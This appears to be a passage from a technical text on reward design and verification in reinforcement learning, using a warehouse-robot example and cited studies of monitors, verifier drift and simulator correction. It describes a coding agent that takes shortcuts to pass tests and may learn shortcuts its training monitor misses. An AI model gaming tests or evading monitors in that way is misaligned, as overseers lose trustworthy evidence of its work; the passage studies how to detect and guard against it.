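An alarm is a check on an invariant that people monitor but the reward doesn't use. Because training doesn't push the policy to pass this check, a change in how often the alarm goes off is informative. But training also does nothing to prevent the violation. A designer can partly fix this by measuring the invariant separately for the reward and the alarm. In the warehouse, the reward might use the stock log to protect shelf C, while a simulated camera over the shelf serves as the alarm.

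Once the designer adds the alarm to the reward, the alarm may stop firing because the policy no longer breaks the invariant, or because the policy has learned to break it in a way that the check misses. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen Team, gives an example of both the benefit of adding the alarm and this ambiguity. The team trained a coding agent with a monitor that looked for shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online, and penalised runs that used them. The table gives averages over three SWE-bench test sets.

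| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes tests, monitor finds a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passes tests, monitor finds none | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passes tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell, as it should if the agent gave up shortcuts and solved only some of those tasks without them. But the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so the 60.53% could include shortcuts the monitor doesn't recognise. The team reduced this risk by adding new patterns during training and having a language model review samples from the current policy, including runs that passed without triggering the monitor. A second monitor kept out of training would give stronger evidence.

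An alarm also becomes a less independent test when the designer uses it to choose between checkpoints. If twenty checkpoints each break an invariant in 5% of runs, and the designer tests each on 60 independent runs, the chance that at least one shows no violations is about 61%. A checkpoint released because of that clean result would still break the invariant in 5% of runs. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new runs corrects for this selection effect.

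### When tests need renewing

The Qwen Team concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". Its training results support this for tests of open-ended programming work, where nobody can write down everything the user wants. The claim is too strong for a narrow rule with reliable evidence. A check that total stock stays at 57 is just as accurate when the robot improves, although a better robot may find violations that don't change the total. The assumption that the old mutants resemble the policy's current behaviour does go out of date.

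Learned verifiers can also lose accuracy. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), the rank correlation between a frozen verifier and an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy trained. Retraining the verifier on its own labels raised the correlation to a peak of 0.50 after the first update, but it fell back to 0.19 after the fourth, so new labels have to come from a source other than the verifier.

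Testing a check only on the newest policy's runs causes a different problem. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider tasks where a run must satisfy two conditions, and a tester judges the check on one condition by how well it predicts overall success. Their measure is the chance that the check scores a random successful run above a random failed one, with ties counting as half. If a share $q$ of the failed runs satisfy the checked condition and fail on the other, a perfect check gets

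$$(1-q)\times 1 + q\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

Suppose the check tests whether a run leaves shelf C alone. Early in training, 20% of failed runs leave it alone, and a perfect check scores 0.90. Later, the policy rarely touches C, so 96% of failed runs have some other cause, and the same perfect check scores 0.52, barely better than chance. A designer who sees this drop might retrain or replace a check that works.

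In an experiment on an electrocardiogram benchmark, Cieślak and Łubiński found that retraining a check on recent runs labelled only by overall success led to more constraint violations in every paired comparison. Keeping examples of the check's own kind of failure in the data prevented this increase. Planted violations can supply those examples even when the policy rarely produces them. The designer should therefore keep the old mutants, add new ones based on what the current policy does, and score each check against its own invariant.

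There is no general schedule for repeating these tests. *The Verification Tax* (2026) estimates how long an audit stays valid by dividing the error a user can tolerate by the rate at which the error drifts. Its result concerns the calibration of predictions, where drift may be gradual. A policy that discovers a new shortcut can change within a few updates, so it is better to retest after a new checkpoint or a new tool than on fixed dates.

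### Comparing the simulator with the real system

All these tests depend on someone thinking of the invariant, on evidence of the state that doesn't come from the verifier, and on a simulator that records the relevant fact. A held-out panel relaxes the first requirement a little, because people with different concerns may have built its verifiers, but it can't relax the third. The original warehouse simulator doesn't record breakage, so no verifier, mutant, alarm or planted exploit that relies on it will reveal breakage.

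Only the real system can reveal such a variable. Wan and colleagues' SureSim method pairs a small number of real trials with simulated ones and shifts the simulated estimate by the average difference between them. Suppose 98% of 1,000 simulated warehouse runs are acceptable, and the designer repeats 40 of them with a real robot. Of these, 39 were acceptable in the simulator but only 31 are acceptable in reality. The average difference is 20 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 78%. If the simulated and real results disagree on only eight runs, the uncertainty from the real trials is about 12 points either way.

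The correction shows that something is missing, but not what. It also works only if people judge the real outcome by more than the simulator's records. A real robot that damages goods by handling them too fast will still produce the right counts, so the trials will agree with the simulator unless someone opens the boxes. Clerks and customers may notice harms that the designer didn't think to measure, so their complaints and returned goods are useful evidence.

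If fast handling breaks 5% of items, five real runs of ten items have a 92% chance of breaking at least one. If it breaks one item in a thousand, the chance is only 5%, so the designer would probably see nothing wrong. These trials must use the trained policy, since a person carrying the items carefully would never produce the damage. The designer also has to repeat them after retraining. Wan and colleagues make the same point about SureSim's correction, which its developers tested on only one frozen policy.
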